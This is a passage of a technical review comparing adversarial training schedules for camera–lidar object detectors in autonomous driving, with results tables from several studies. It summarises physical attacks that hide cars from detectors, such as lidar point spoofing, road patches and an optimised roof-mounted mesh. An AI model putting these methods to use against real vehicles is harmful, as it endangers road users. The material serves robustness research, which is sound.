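Kim and Ghosh compared the schedules on AVOD, a detector that draws three-dimensional boxes around cars using a camera image and an overhead view of the lidar points. In the first version they tested, the fusion layers average corresponding features from the camera and lidar branches. Kim and Ghosh trained on 3,712 scenes from KITTI, a dataset of recorded street scenes, and tested on 3,769 others.

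The noise was heavy. Its standard deviation was about 191 for pixel values, which range from 0 to 255, and 0.15 metres for the coordinates of lidar points. For each trained detector, Kim and Ghosh added noise to one sensor at a time and reported the lower of the two average precisions (AP), as well as the difference between them. The results for cars of moderate difficulty, in percent, were:

| Training | Clean AP | Lowest AP, noise in one source | Difference between sources | AP, noise in both |
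|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean data only | 72.74 | 41.84 | 22.42 | 26.35 |
| joint | 66.68 | 52.72 | 12.72 | 47.71 |
| alternating | 67.61 | 57.61 | 8.73 | 56.24 |
| worst-source | 67.10 | 62.14 | 3.42 | 55.41 |

Worst-source training raised the lowest AP by about 20 points and nearly equalised AP across the two sensors. All three schedules lowered clean AP by 5 to 6 points at this difficulty level, but by about one point or less for easy and hard cars.

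Joint training did worse than the other schedules even with noise in both sources. It minimises the loss for exactly that condition, so a poor choice of objective cannot explain the result. Kim and Ghosh suggest that the branches learned poor features from corrupted data and that mean fusion made the problem worse. Some of the advantage of attacking one source at a time may therefore come from easier training, because one source is always clean and still gives the network a usable signal.

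Worst-source training also beat alternating training less consistently than the moderate results suggest. The lowest AP for easy cars was 71.65 with worst-source training and 71.66 with alternating training. For hard cars, it was 56.78 with worst-source training and 55.90 with alternating training. When Kim and Ghosh scored only the boxes' positions as seen from above, alternating training scored slightly higher at moderate difficulty, 79.56 against 78.90.

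### When alternation is enough

Kim and Ghosh give two reasons why alternation did nearly as well. First, training updated the whole network, so both the branches and the fusion layers could adapt. Second, the loss of a deep network is not convex, so an indirect method may be enough for two sources. The number of sources matters because alternation uses only $1/k$ of its attacked batches on the weakest of $k$ sources, which is half for two sources and a tenth for ten.

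Their other experiments show that the type of fusion layer matters too. The *latent ensemble layer*, their own design, learns which features from the two branches to mix, with a penalty that keeps each mixture small. Concatenation places all features side by side and lets later layers combine them freely. Kim and Ghosh also tried fine-tuning, in which they trained the detector on clean data first and then updated only the layers from the fusion onwards. In one experiment they replaced the Gaussian noise with downsampling, which removes three quarters of the lidar's laser lines or of the image's rows. The lowest single-source AP at moderate difficulty was:

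| Fusion, training and corruption | Clean data only | Joint | Alternating | Worst-source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mean, whole network, noise | 41.84 | 52.72 | 57.61 | 62.14 |
| mean, fine-tuning, noise | 41.84 | 45.66 | 56.20 | 53.85 |
| latent ensemble, whole network, noise | 53.95 | 58.25 | 55.48 | 60.39 |
| latent ensemble, fine-tuning, noise | 53.95 | 57.28 | 52.14 | 55.61 |
| latent ensemble, whole network, downsampling | 51.66 | 53.49 | 53.34 | 57.85 |
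| concatenation, fine-tuning, noise | 30.27 | 54.50 | 37.23 | 55.12 |

Alternation beat joint training only with mean fusion. With concatenation, it fell 18 points behind worst-source training, though its clean AP was higher (72.98 versus 66.79). Kim and Ghosh cite the concatenation result as support for their first reason, since the branches could not adapt during fine-tuning. But alternation was the best schedule when they fine-tuned the detector with mean fusion, so fixed branches alone do not explain the failure. They also suggest that concatenation lets the network form overly complex combinations of features, which need stronger guidance from the training loss. On this evidence, worst-source training is the safer choice, because it was best in four of the six settings and never ranked last among the three schedules.

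### Why random noise says little about attacks

The gap between noise and an attack widens with the size of the input because random changes partly cancel out. If a linear model gives the same weight $w$ to each of $d$ numbers in a source, an attack that changes each number by $\varepsilon$ shifts the output by $d\,\varepsilon w$. Independent noise with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ typically shifts it by only $\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon w$. For an image with a million numbers, the attack shifts the output a thousand times as far as the noise does. This helps explain why Kim and Ghosh needed noise that nearly obliterates the picture, whereas attacks on images usually stay within a few intensity levels.

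The noise distribution also stays the same throughout training. A branch can learn to suppress noise by averaging neighbouring pixels, and this filter will work on the next noisy batch. An attacker computes each perturbation against the current network, including any filter it has learned, and can choose a pattern that passes through the filter. A schedule that succeeds against noise may therefore have taught the branches only to filter noise. The poor result of joint training may not carry over to attacks either, because small perturbations leave both sources readable. Kim and Ghosh name attacks on deep fusion models as a subject for future work.

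### A precedent: several kinds of perturbation on one input

Researchers have compared similar schedules, with real attacks, for image classifiers that must withstand several kinds of perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on CIFAR10 against small changes to all pixels, bounded in the maximum norm, and against changes bounded in the L1 norm, which can be large if they affect few pixels. A network trained only on maximum-norm changes withstood both kinds on 16.4 percent of test images. Training on the average of the two losses raised this to 59.4 percent, and training on the larger loss raised it to 61.1 percent. Networks trained on one kind withstood that kind on 71.0 percent of images for the maximum norm and 66.2 percent for the L1 norm, so the best possible result without any trade-off would have been 66.2 percent.

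The gap between average and maximum training was small, perhaps because both networks reached 100 percent accuracy on their training data, which left either objective little to correct.

Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, use a method similar to rotation, drawing one kind of perturbation at random for each batch. They conjecture that training must cover all the kinds but need not use them all at once. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) treats this random choice and averaging over all the kinds as two algorithms for the same objective.

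Croce and Hein (2021) compared the methods directly in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*. They took a CIFAR10 network that already resisted attacks bounded in the maximum norm and trained it for three more epochs (passes through the data) against three kinds of attack. The share of images on which it withstood all three rose from 7.7 percent to 41.0 percent with random choice, 40.6 percent with the average and 42.2 percent with the maximum. Random choice came within about a percentage point of the maximum in roughly a third of the training time.

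Maini and colleagues found that whether average or maximum training worked better depended on the dataset, and that both were hard to tune. On MNIST, maximum training exceeded 40 percent accuracy under the worst attack in only a tenth of the settings they tried, and average training was even more sensitive to the settings. Nearly all the networks withstood gradient-based attacks on more than half of the images, and most of the further loss in accuracy came from an attack that does not use gradients. Training had partly hidden the useful gradients instead of removing the weakness. It could also hide the gradients for one source of a fusion network, and a test with PGD alone would miss the remaining weakness.

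### What changes when the kinds are sources

Perturbations of one image compete for the same pixels. For a simple classification task, Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can do better than guessing, on average, against two particular kinds of perturbation. With several sources, a single-source attack leaves the others clean, so the network could in principle still answer correctly from them. The proof does not apply to that case, and single-source robustness may be easier to achieve. Sources also compete in Kim and Ghosh's linear model, but there the cause is that any shared weight removed from one source must go to another.

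Mixing kinds of perturbation within an attack gave Maini and colleagues their best results, but the same approach is of little use for switching between sources, because an attack that switches sensors has to start again. Their algorithm tries one PGD step of every kind and keeps the result with the highest loss. After a few steps on the camera, a lidar perturbation one step long would have to produce a higher loss than a camera perturbation several steps long. The attack would probably stay with the source that did the most damage at the first step, even if another source were more vulnerable to a full attack.

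Croce and Hein's own shortcut does not transfer to multiple input sources either. They train only on attacks in the L1 and maximum norms, and the network also becomes robust to Euclidean perturbations. A linear classifier that withstands both kinds of attack also withstands their weighted averages, which include fairly large Euclidean perturbations. But averaging a camera perturbation and a lidar perturbation leaves the radar data unchanged, so each source needs its own attacks.

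Budgets are a problem in both settings. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization (2019)* reports that minimising the maximum has a slight advantage over minimising the average, but not in every case, and especially not when the attacks differ greatly in strength. Such differences are likely when the sources' budgets have different units. If the lidar budget is very large, worst-source training will use lidar attacks in almost every batch and will hardly train the network against camera attacks.

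### Choosing the attack with a bandit rule

An adaptive schedule can estimate which attack is currently the most harmful without running all of them at every step. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, use such a schedule for vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They treat the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines while playing them. At training step $n$, the program picks the perturbation $i$ with the highest value of

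$$r_i + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_i}},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times it has already used perturbation $i$. The reward $r_i$ is the amount by which the perturbation raises the loss above its clean value. The second term grows for perturbations that the program has neglected, so it keeps checking whether they have become harmful.

Suppose a camera attack has reward 1.0 and a lidar attack has reward 0.5, with $\alpha=1$. After 92 camera attacks and 8 lidar attacks, their values are 1.22 and 1.26, so the program tries the lidar attack again. If the lidar attack has become more harmful, its reward rises and the program uses it more often. In this way, the schedule can find unequal frequencies like the two-to-one ratio in the linear example.

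Guo and colleagues rescale the rewards by their recent mean and spread, and count uses over a window of 100 steps because the network keeps changing. The paper's equation rewards harmful perturbations, but its pseudocode updates the rule with the negative of the loss. Taken literally, the pseudocode would favour the mildest perturbations, so engineers who copy the method should check the sign of the reward.

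Besides the bandit rule, training includes worst-case noise on the robot's actions and a small PGD attack on the images. Guo and colleagues tested the robot model $\pi_0$ on simulated tasks under 17 perturbations of images, instructions, actions and surroundings. The table gives success rates in percent; the averages for images and instructions are calculated here from the paper's individual results.

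| Training | Six image perturbations | Three instruction perturbations | All 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no robust training | 62.6 | 80.9 | 62.6 |
| random choice of input perturbation | 69.9 | 69.3 | 61.8 |
| bandit rule, without action noise | 87.0 | 77.4 | 71.7 |
| full method without bandit rule | 75.6 | 78.4 | 69.3 |
| full method | 90.0 | 88.5 | 76.6 |

Removing the bandit rule from the full method lowered the overall average by 7.3 points. The drop came from input perturbations, while the average for action perturbations, which the rule does not select, stayed at 53.3 percent. Choosing perturbations at random, the closest equivalent of alternation, did slightly worse overall than no robust training. Guo and colleagues suspect that random choice made the model overfit to a few easy perturbations. The result is evidence against the conjecture that training on every kind of perturbation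 is enough, at least when there are many kinds of unequal difficulty. The bandit rule needed little tuning, since changing its settings moved the average for image perturbations only between 89.3 and 90.7 percent.

The bandit in this experiment chooses among types of perturbation, not among sources. Several types affect the same camera image, and most are ordinary distortions such as rotated pictures or reworded instructions. To adapt the method to single-source attacks, an engineer would make each source one option and use the loss increase under a PGD attack on that source as its reward. Training would then use one attack per batch, as in alternation, while concentrating on the weakest source, as in worst-source training. The reward would still depend on the budgets, so a source with a large budget would receive most of the attacks. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*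 points out that adapting the attack to each source's vulnerability conflicts with recent fast methods of adversarial training. It instead computes a vulnerability weight for each source, so that training gives priority to the more vulnerable ones.

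## Training one branch or both: experiments on camera–lidar 2D detection

In a study published at a computer vision conference in January 2022, Wang and colleagues tested per-branch and joint training on camera–lidar detectors, using computed attacks instead of random noise. Training on attacks against the camera image often made the detectors less robust to those same attacks. Training on attacks against either source usually lowered robustness to attacks on the other. Joint training avoided some of this damage but brought only small gains. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to unrealistically strong training attacks. That explanation is doubtful, because camera-only detectors have gained a lot from training with an image budget four times as large.

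### Detectors and data

The detectors draw two-dimensional boxes on the camera image, as ordinary camera detectors do, so Wang and colleagues could compare fusion networks with single-sensor networks of the same design. Their four main detectors are all versions of YOLOv4. One receives only the image, and another receives only the lidar data, as a depth map. The other two are the early-fusion detector and the middle-fusion detector. The middle-fusion detector, which Wang and colleagues call "late fusion", joins the features of its two branches just before the layers that draw the boxes.

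The main experiments trained detectors to find cars, pedestrians and cyclists, using a tenth of the frames in Waymo's dataset and only the front camera. The detectors were tested on the first frame of each of 202 validation recordings. They were trained from scratch because a network pretrained on photographs might rely on the image and ignore the lidar.

A second set of experiments used KITTI and added AVOD, the car detector from Kim and Ghosh's study. The YOLO detectors started from weights learned on Waymo, so the two sets of results are not fully independent. The attack tests on KITTI used 118 frames.

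### Attacks on the whole input or only inside car boxes

Each attack changes a sensor's data either everywhere or only inside the boxes around cars. A lidar attack moves the measured points in space, which changes the depth map computed from them. The training budgets were 2 intensity levels for the image and 0.3 metres for the lidar. Wang and colleagues halved the lidar budget for AVOD because lidar attacks harmed that model much more. They suspect the cause is AVOD's overhead view of the points, which preserves every displacement. Projecting the points into a depth map and filling the gaps between them smooths out some of the displacement.

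A detector's loss has one part for errors in box coordinates and another for errors in class labels. The attacks in this study maximised only the coordinate part. The training attacks took one step, and the test attacks used PGD with a range of budgets. Adversarial training lasted 25 epochs, compared with 300 for training on clean data.

The experiments used six kinds of adversarial training. The attacks perturbed the image, the lidar input or both at once, and covered either the whole input or only the car boxes. Whole-image attacks include car-box attacks as a special case, so in theory whole-image training should be the more cautious choice.

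### The cost on clean data

On Waymo, adversarial training on whole-image attacks lowered the early-fusion detector's clean mAP from 0.361 to 0.200, below that of either single-sensor detector without adversarial training. Training on whole-lidar attacks lowered it less, to 0.301, and lowered the middle-fusion detector's from 0.350 to 0.295. When the lidar attacks were confined to the car boxes, early fusion scored 0.338 and middle fusion 0.331.

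On KITTI, Wang and colleagues measured clean mAP after every kind of training:

| Detector | No adversarial training | Whole image | Image, car boxes | Whole lidar | Lidar, car boxes | Joint, whole inputs | Joint, car boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| image only | 0.441 | 0.346 | 0.380 | – | – | – | – |
| lidar only | 0.323 | – | – | 0.259 | 0.274 | – | – |
| early fusion | 0.478 | 0.411 | 0.441 | 0.398 | 0.412 | 0.424 | 0.446 |
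| middle fusion | 0.450 | 0.403 | 0.422 | 0.403 | 0.417 | 0.405 | 0.428 |
| AVOD (cars only) | 0.744 | 0.685 | 0.709 | 0.653 | 0.699 | 0.672 | 0.713 |

Restricting the attacks to car boxes preserved more clean accuracy in all eleven comparisons. One possible reason is that these attacks leave pedestrians and cyclists untouched, and both classes count towards the YOLO detectors' mAP. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the advantage also appears with AVOD, which detects only cars.

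The results on the two datasets differ more than Wang and colleagues imply by calling them highly consistent. Whole-image training reduced the early-fusion detector's clean mAP by 45 percent on Waymo but only 14 percent on KITTI. Whole-lidar training reduced it more than whole-image training did on KITTI, but much less on Waymo. Also on KITTI, the image-only detector lost 22 percent of its clean accuracy, more than either YOLO fusion detector, although Wang and colleagues write that adversarial training affects image-only detectors' clean accuracy about as much as that of fusion detectors, or less.

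### Robustness after training

The results under attack on Waymo appear in the paper as curves, which Wang and colleagues describe in words. Compared with the same detector before adversarial training, the fusion detectors changed as follows:

| Training attacks | Robustness to image attacks | Robustness to lidar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| whole image | early fusion worse, except at very large budgets; middle fusion better, but only against whole-image attacks | much worse |
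| image, car boxes | little improvement | somewhat worse |
| whole lidar | mostly worse | better against whole-lidar attacks, worse against car-box attacks |
| lidar, car boxes | early fusion worse, middle fusion almost unchanged | better against whole-lidar attacks, slightly worse against car-box attacks |
| joint, whole inputs | early fusion slightly better against whole-image attacks; middle fusion worse | better against whole-lidar attacks, worse against car-box attacks |

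The most surprising result is that the early-fusion detector trained on whole-image attacks did worse against those attacks than the detector trained only on clean data. It did better only at budgets so large that every detector performed very badly. Training on car-box attacks gave almost the same robustness to whole-image attacks and much more robustness to car-box attacks.

Before adversarial training, early fusion withstood whole-image attacks much better than middle fusion did. Afterwards the two designs were about equally robust, so an engineer who plans to use adversarial training might gain little robustness by choosing early fusion. Adversarial training also removed most of the fusion detectors' advantage over the image-only detector under car-box image attacks.

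Lidar training worked better against attacks on the lidar input. Training on whole-lidar or car-box attacks made early fusion clearly more robust to whole-lidar attacks. But the original detector already withstood car-box lidar attacks quite well, and all the adversarially trained versions scored lower than it did under those attacks.

### Damage to the other source

Wang and colleagues borrow a term from economics, *externality*, for the effect that training on one source has on robustness to attacks on the other. In their experiments, this effect was almost always negative. Training on whole-image attacks caused the largest losses, and middle fusion generally lost more robustness than early fusion. Lidar training reduced robustness to image attacks less than image training reduced robustness to lidar attacks. Middle fusion trained on car-box lidar attacks was the only combination without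 a noticeable loss.

Part of the damage is a loss of clean accuracy. After whole-image training, the early-fusion detector scored 0.200 without any attack, so it could hardly have matched the original detector under a weak lidar attack. Suppose an attack lowers one detector's mAP from 0.36 to 0.25 and another's from 0.20 to 0.19. The second detector scores lower, but the attack barely affected it. The score under attack is what matters for a car on the road, but someone trying to improve the training also needs to know the cause, because a general loss of accuracy calls for a different remedy from a new weakness to lidar attacks. Differences in clean accuracy could also account for much of the ranking under the car-box lidar attacks, since those attacks did so little harm to the original detector.

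The AVOD results are clearer evidence that the sources affect each other. Adversarial training on one source slightly increased robustness to attacks on that source and decreased robustness to attacks on the other. After joint training, robustness to lidar attacks was about the same as after lidar training alone, but robustness to image attacks was much higher, recovering most or all of what had been lost through lidar training.

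### Joint training

Joint training also gave the best overall results for the YOLO detectors, but the improvement over no adversarial training was small and uneven. Early fusion improved against both kinds of whole-input attack, while middle fusion remained worse than its original version against image attacks. No jointly trained detector matched the original under lidar attacks inside car boxes.

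Here too, training on attacks confined to car boxes almost always gave more robustness than joint training on whole-input attacks, even against attacks on the whole image or the whole point cloud. The choice of objective doesn't easily explain this result. Whole-input joint training is meant to minimise the loss under exactly those attacks, or under stronger ones that combine them, so a good optimiser should have found a network at least as robust as the one trained on weaker attacks. Kim and Ghosh's joint training similarly did worse than other schedules even with noise in both sources.

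Wang and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion in the supplement than in the main text. They write that training on one sensor can make a detector robust to attacks on that sensor, but that protecting the whole detector requires joint training. This fits AVOD well but not the early-fusion YOLO detector on Waymo, which whole-image training made more vulnerable to image attacks.

### Overfitting to an unrealistic attack

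Wang and colleagues explain the failure of whole-input training as a form of overfitting. They argue that an attacker who can change every pixel is stronger than any realistic opponent, so a detector trained against such an attacker becomes too cautious. Their example is a middle-fusion detector that, after whole-image training, draws a far too large box around a car. The box is safe in that it contains the car, but the vehicle's planning software can no longer determine where the car ends and free road begins.

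Oversized boxes would also lower the mAP. Under a common rule, a box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. If a predicted box of 150 by 150 pixels fully contains a true box of 100 by 100, the share is 10,000 out of 22,500, or 44 percent, so the evaluation counts a false detection and a missed car even though the detector found the car. The paper shows this behaviour in one scene and does not measure how often it occurs, so its contribution to the drop from 0.361 to 0.200 is unknown.

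The explanation combines two claims that the experiments cannot separate. Training on whole-image attacks may be harmful because the attacks are too strong, or because they change the background, which car-box attacks leave intact. Training on whole-image attacks with a smaller budget would help distinguish the two. If whole-image training with a budget of 1 intensity level worked as well as car-box training with a budget of 2, attack strength would be the more likely cause.

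"Overfitting" is also an odd name for some of the results. A network that overfits to an attack should do well against that attack and badly against others, but the early-fusion detector did badly against whole-image attacks too. It may have adapted to the one-step version of the attack used in training and remained vulnerable to PGD, a known failure called catastrophic overfitting. Checking this would have required testing the detectors with the one-step attack as well.

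### Were the training attacks too weak or the training too short?

One-step attacks can be enough to train a more robust camera-only detector. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Wang (2019) trained detectors from scratch on one-step attacks with a random start and a budget of 8 intensity levels. They tested on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs with 20 object classes. Without adversarial training, the detector's mAP fell from 72.1 percent to 0.0 under PGD attacks on the box coordinates and to 1.5 under attacks on the class labels. After training only on coordinate attacks, as in the camera–lidar study, it scored 26.5 and 23.7 percent under the same two attacks, but its clean mAP fell to 51.9 percent. The robust detectors' scores stayed fairly stable as the number of PGD steps grew, which is evidence against catastrophic overfitting.

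Zhang and Wang also obtained large gains with YOLOv3, the predecessor of the detector that Wang and colleagues used. For each image, Zhang and Wang's method picks the more harmful of a label attack and a coordinate attack. It raised YOLOv3's mAP from 0.1 to 27.6 percent under one published attack and from 8.1 to 44.3 percent under another. One-step training, attacks on box coordinates and a YOLO design therefore do not rule out robustness. A detector can also learn from attacks with a budget of 2 levels, at least when the camera is its only source.

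The length of training is a more plausible explanation. Zhang and Wang last lowered the learning rate at step 80,000, after about 155 passes through their training data, while the camera–lidar detectors were trained for 25 passes. But Wang and colleagues also tried a conventional schedule that ran until training converged, which took much longer and did not improve robustness.

Later work on camera detectors suggests that the starting weights matter more than the number of attack steps or the length of training. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) compared ways of training the Faster R-CNN detector on PASCAL VOC. The detector's *backbone*, the large part that extracts features, normally starts from weights learned on clean photographs. Adversarial training from those weights reached 19.0 percent average precision under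 attacks on the class labels. Precision under these attacks rose to 32.2 percent when the backbone had already undergone adversarial training on a large image collection and was then updated only slowly. Precision on clean images also rose, from 58.5 to 69.7 percent.

The improved recipe used a low-compute attack that reuses gradients from the weight updates. Full ten-step PGD training took ten times as long and reached 32.4 percent, so the stronger training attack made almost no difference. Training up to ten times longer from the ordinary backbone helped only slightly.

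This recipe conflicts with the camera–lidar study, in which Wang and colleagues avoided pretrained weights so that the detector would not neglect the lidar. An adversarially trained image backbone could make the camera branch more robust but also increase the network's reliance on it. Li and colleagues tested only single-source detectors, so their results do not show which effect would be larger in a fusion network.

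The image-only detector's results in the camera–lidar study are the best argument that fusion itself causes some of the trouble. Wang and colleagues trained this detector on the same image attacks, and it became more robust to whole-image attacks with budgets up to about 5 levels. If one-step attacks or short training were the only causes, it would be expected to suffer too. However, it had more room to improve, because early fusion withstood whole-image attacks much better before any adversarial training. If training brought both detectors to a similar level, the image-only detector would become more robust and the fusion detector less so.

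### Was the test attack strong enough?

The original early-fusion detector performed unusually well under attack. In Zhang and Wang's tests, an attack budget of only 2 levels lowered the mAP of a camera detector without adversarial training from about 72 percent to about 4, a result that is easy to improve on. In the camera–lidar study, the original early-fusion detector outperformed its adversarially trained version until the budget became very large. The depth data may have helped it, as the authors believe, or the attack may have missed more harmful perturbations.

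The strength of an attack on a detector depends on its step size and on which output it targets. Li and colleagues re-tested a published defence whose developers had reported 41.5 percent average precision under attack. With the same budget but smaller PGD steps, the precision fell to 0.7 percent. They also found that, against adversarially trained detectors, attacks on box coordinates are much weaker than attacks on class labels. One version of Faster R-CNN kept 40.3 percent under box-coordinate attacks but only 19.0 percent under class-label attacks.

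Wang and colleagues attacked only the coordinate part of the loss and do not state how many PGD steps they used. A stronger attack could lower all their detectors' scores, and could change the ranking if the original detectors lost the most. If a weak attack leaves most detections intact, the scores mainly reflect clean accuracy, which is highest without adversarial training. This would produce the reported pattern even if adversarial training had made the detectors less sensitive to perturbations. However, coordinate attacks are not always weak, since they reduced the score of Zhang and Wang's original detector to zero. Repeating the camera–lidar tests with attacks on both parts of the loss would show whether the choice of attack explains the pattern.

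In a transferred attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on one detector and applies it to another whose weights are unknown. Results with these attacks were broadly similar. Whole-image training clearly improved the early-fusion detector's robustness to perturbations from an image-only detector trained the same way. No such improvement appeared for lidar attacks. Image training may therefore protect against attackers without access to the network, even where it fails against attackers with access. However, training directly on transferred image perturbations severely reduced the early-fusion detector's performance on unperturbed inputs.

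### How much could chance explain?

The largest effects are too big to be artefacts of the small test sets. A rough calculation for this report gives a standard error of about 0.03 for a score of 0.36, treating the score as a simple proportion over 202 independent frames. The drop from 0.361 to 0.200 is about five times that standard error. Mean average precision is not a simple proportion, however, and it can be less stable because a class with few examples, such as cyclists, has the same weight as any other. Taking one frame from each recording was still sensible, since neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene and add little new information.

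The 0.011 gap between early and middle fusion on Waymo could easily be due to chance, and so could the slight gains from joint training, especially on the 118 KITTI frames. The advantage of car-box training in clean accuracy is more credible because it appeared in every comparison on KITTI. However, those comparisons are not independent, since the detectors shared training data and the YOLO detectors also took their starting weights from the same earlier experiments.

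The results also come from a narrow range of designs. Both YOLO fusion detectors turn the lidar data into an image, which weakens attacks on it. AVOD does not, and training it on one source did improve that source's robustness. But the AVOD experiments also used a different learning-rate schedule and a smaller lidar budget, so the cause of the better result is unclear. The damage to the other source appeared in both detector families, so it is the better supported of the two negative findings.

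### Evidence from 2023 to 2026

No one appears to have directly replicated the training experiments. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, still lists the fragility of multimodal perception as an overlooked challenge. Several newer attacks are relevant to whether car-box perturbations are the right ones to train on.

Car-box lidar attacks probably have little impact because of the limits placed on the attacker. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes an attack that adds a limited number of points above a car instead of moving existing ones. MVX-Net, a fusion detector, then fails to detect the car, although the camera image is unchanged. Robustness to small shifts of existing points is therefore weak evidence of robustness to inserted points.

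Attacks on the camera can be carried out physically outside the car boxes as well as inside them. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes a printed patch of 2 by 2.5 metres on the road, seven metres in front of the vehicle. In the paper's digital tests, this patch reduced the mAP of one camera–lidar detector from 0.824 to 0.353 and that of another from 0.886 to 0.553, while the mAP of four other fusion detectors barely fell. A patch on the target vehicle worked against all six detectors and lowered the average detection score for that vehicle from 0.728 to 0.156.

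The two detectors that failed under the road patch process the image with a transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the picture. When the researchers retrained one of them with a convolutional network, which works mainly on small areas of the image, its sensitive regions lay closer to the objects. Car-box training therefore suits detectors that are vulnerable mainly at the objects, but it would leave out a realistic attack on detectors that fail when a patch is placed on the road.

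Adversarial training has also given better results in other fusion systems. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* reports robustness gains of 11 to 22 percent on three datasets with a method that penalises reliance on vulnerable sources. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* describes an adversarial object that, when placed on a vehicle, hides the vehicle from camera–lidar detectors. Adversarial training combined with *feature denoising*, which filters the network's internal features, significantly improved robustness to this attack.

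## Adversarial training of 3D detectors against physical objects and patches

Adversarial training worked far better in one study of 3D detection than for Wang and colleagues' 2D detectors. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, James Tu and colleagues trained a camera–lidar detector against an adversarial object on the roof of a car. The training reduced the attack's success rate from 49.76 to 10.82 percent and lowered average precision on clean data by less than one point. But the object appears in both the camera image and the lidar point cloud, so the experiment only partly tests robustness to single-source attacks. Researchers have since published many attacks on newer camera–lidar detectors but very little work on adversarial training against them.

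### From pixels to places in 3D

A 3D detector must locate objects in metres, not just in the image. Many recent detectors do this on a *bird's-eye view*, a map of the vehicle's surroundings seen from above. Lidar points fit into this map directly because they have 3D coordinates. A pixel gives only a direction, so the detector must also determine how far along it to place the image features. MMF, the detector that Tu and colleagues used, does this by matching pixels with lidar points. BEVFusion, a newer detector, estimates the depth of each part of the image and distributes the features accordingly.

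Either method can produce an error far from its source. The roof of a car 10 metres ahead and a hedge 60 metres away may occupy neighbouring pixels. If features from the roof are assigned to the hedge, the detector may report a car there, 50 metres from the object that caused the mistake.

Building a bird's-eye-view map can also make a detector easier to attack. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2023) compared two camera-only detectors with the same image backbone, only one of which builds such a map. Small adversarial changes to the pixels altered the image features of both by almost the same amount, but the detector with the map lost more accuracy. The attack activated features in empty parts of the map, where the detector then falsely detected objects.

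### Points that a real lidar can record

Wang and colleagues let their attacker shift lidar points freely within a budget, but a real attacker has less freedom. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving* considers someone at the roadside who fires laser pulses at a passing vehicle's lidar to create false points, and lists three constraints. Each of the sensor's rays can record at most one point. A false point must lie at the vertical angle of one of the sensor's lasers; a common model has 64, between 24.8 degrees below the horizon and 2 degrees above it. The attacker's equipment can place points only within a horizontal range of about 10 degrees.

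The simulated attack in that paper stays within these limits by choosing the angles at random and using gradients only to move each point along its ray. Even so, 20 false points above the roof hid 39 percent of 100 test cars from the fusion detector MVX-Net, and 200 points hid 99 percent. Distant cars were easier to hide, probably because the lidar records fewer real points on them.

With a solid object, both sensors must also record the same shape in the same place. Tu and colleagues criticise an early version of Wang and colleagues' study for perturbing the two sensors' data independently, which may produce combinations that no real object could cause. The criticism applies to joint training, where the detector may learn to resist attacks that cannot happen, but not to the roadside attacker, who changes only the lidar data.

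### A textured object on a car roof

Tu and colleagues' object is a mesh, a closed surface of 320 triangles with 162 corners. It starts as a sphere. The attacker can move the corners within a box, up to 0.8 metres horizontally and 0.5 metres vertically, and can paint the triangles any colours.

To place the object in a recorded scene, the simulation estimates the position of the car's roof from the lidar points. It then simulates laser rays with the same number of beams and rotation rate as the real sensor, and adds a lidar point wherever a ray hits the mesh. A graphics program draws the mesh into the camera image, lit by a simulated sun. Where the mesh and the original scene overlap, the simulation keeps whichever is nearer. Every step from the mesh to the detector's loss is differentiable, so the attacker can compute how moving a corner of the mesh or changing a colour would affect the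 detector's output.

The attacker minimises a loss with three terms. The first rewards hiding the car that carries the object:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{miss}} = -\sum_{b} \mathrm{IoU}(b,b^*)\,\log\big(1-\mathrm{score}(b)\big).$$

Here $b^*$ is the car's true box, and the sum runs over candidate boxes that overlap it and have a confidence score above 0.1. IoU is the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. The term shrinks as the scores approach zero, and candidates that overlap the true box most get the most weight. A second term rewards high scores for boxes where there is no object, and a third keeps the surface smooth.

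The attacker optimises a single mesh for all vehicles in the training data, as Hussain and colleagues did with their ten-second sound. This makes the attack practical because the attacker doesn't have to know the scene in advance. The simulation leaves out reflections, transparency and shadows, so a manufactured object could perform differently. At least for lidar, though, *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) tested whether attacks carry over from simulation to the real world and found simulation to be an effective proxy.

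### Which sensor does the attack work through?

To find out which branch was more vulnerable, Tu and colleagues blocked the gradient to one branch while they optimised the mesh. They tested on KITTI and on XENITH, a larger dataset with 77,818 vehicles recorded in North American cities. An attack counts as a success if the detector misses a car that it had found before, or reports at least one new object that does not exist. The results on XENITH, in percent, were:

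| Detector | Mesh optimised through | Missed cars | False detections | Either failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| camera and lidar | nothing (random mesh) | 5.06 | 4.15 | 9.17 |
| camera and lidar | lidar branch | 9.52 | 6.21 | 15.33 |
| camera and lidar | image branch | 42.81 | 10.78 | 49.59 |
| camera and lidar | both branches | 43.15 | 11.77 | 49.76 |
| lidar only | lidar branch | 23.80 | 10.70 | 32.60 |

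Once the attacker could use the image branch, also attacking the lidar branch barely raised the success rate. On KITTI it raised the rate more, from 28.43 to 34.68 percent. The camera also made attacks through the lidar branch less effective. They succeeded about half as often against the fusion detector as against the lidar-only detector, presumably because the image still showed a car.

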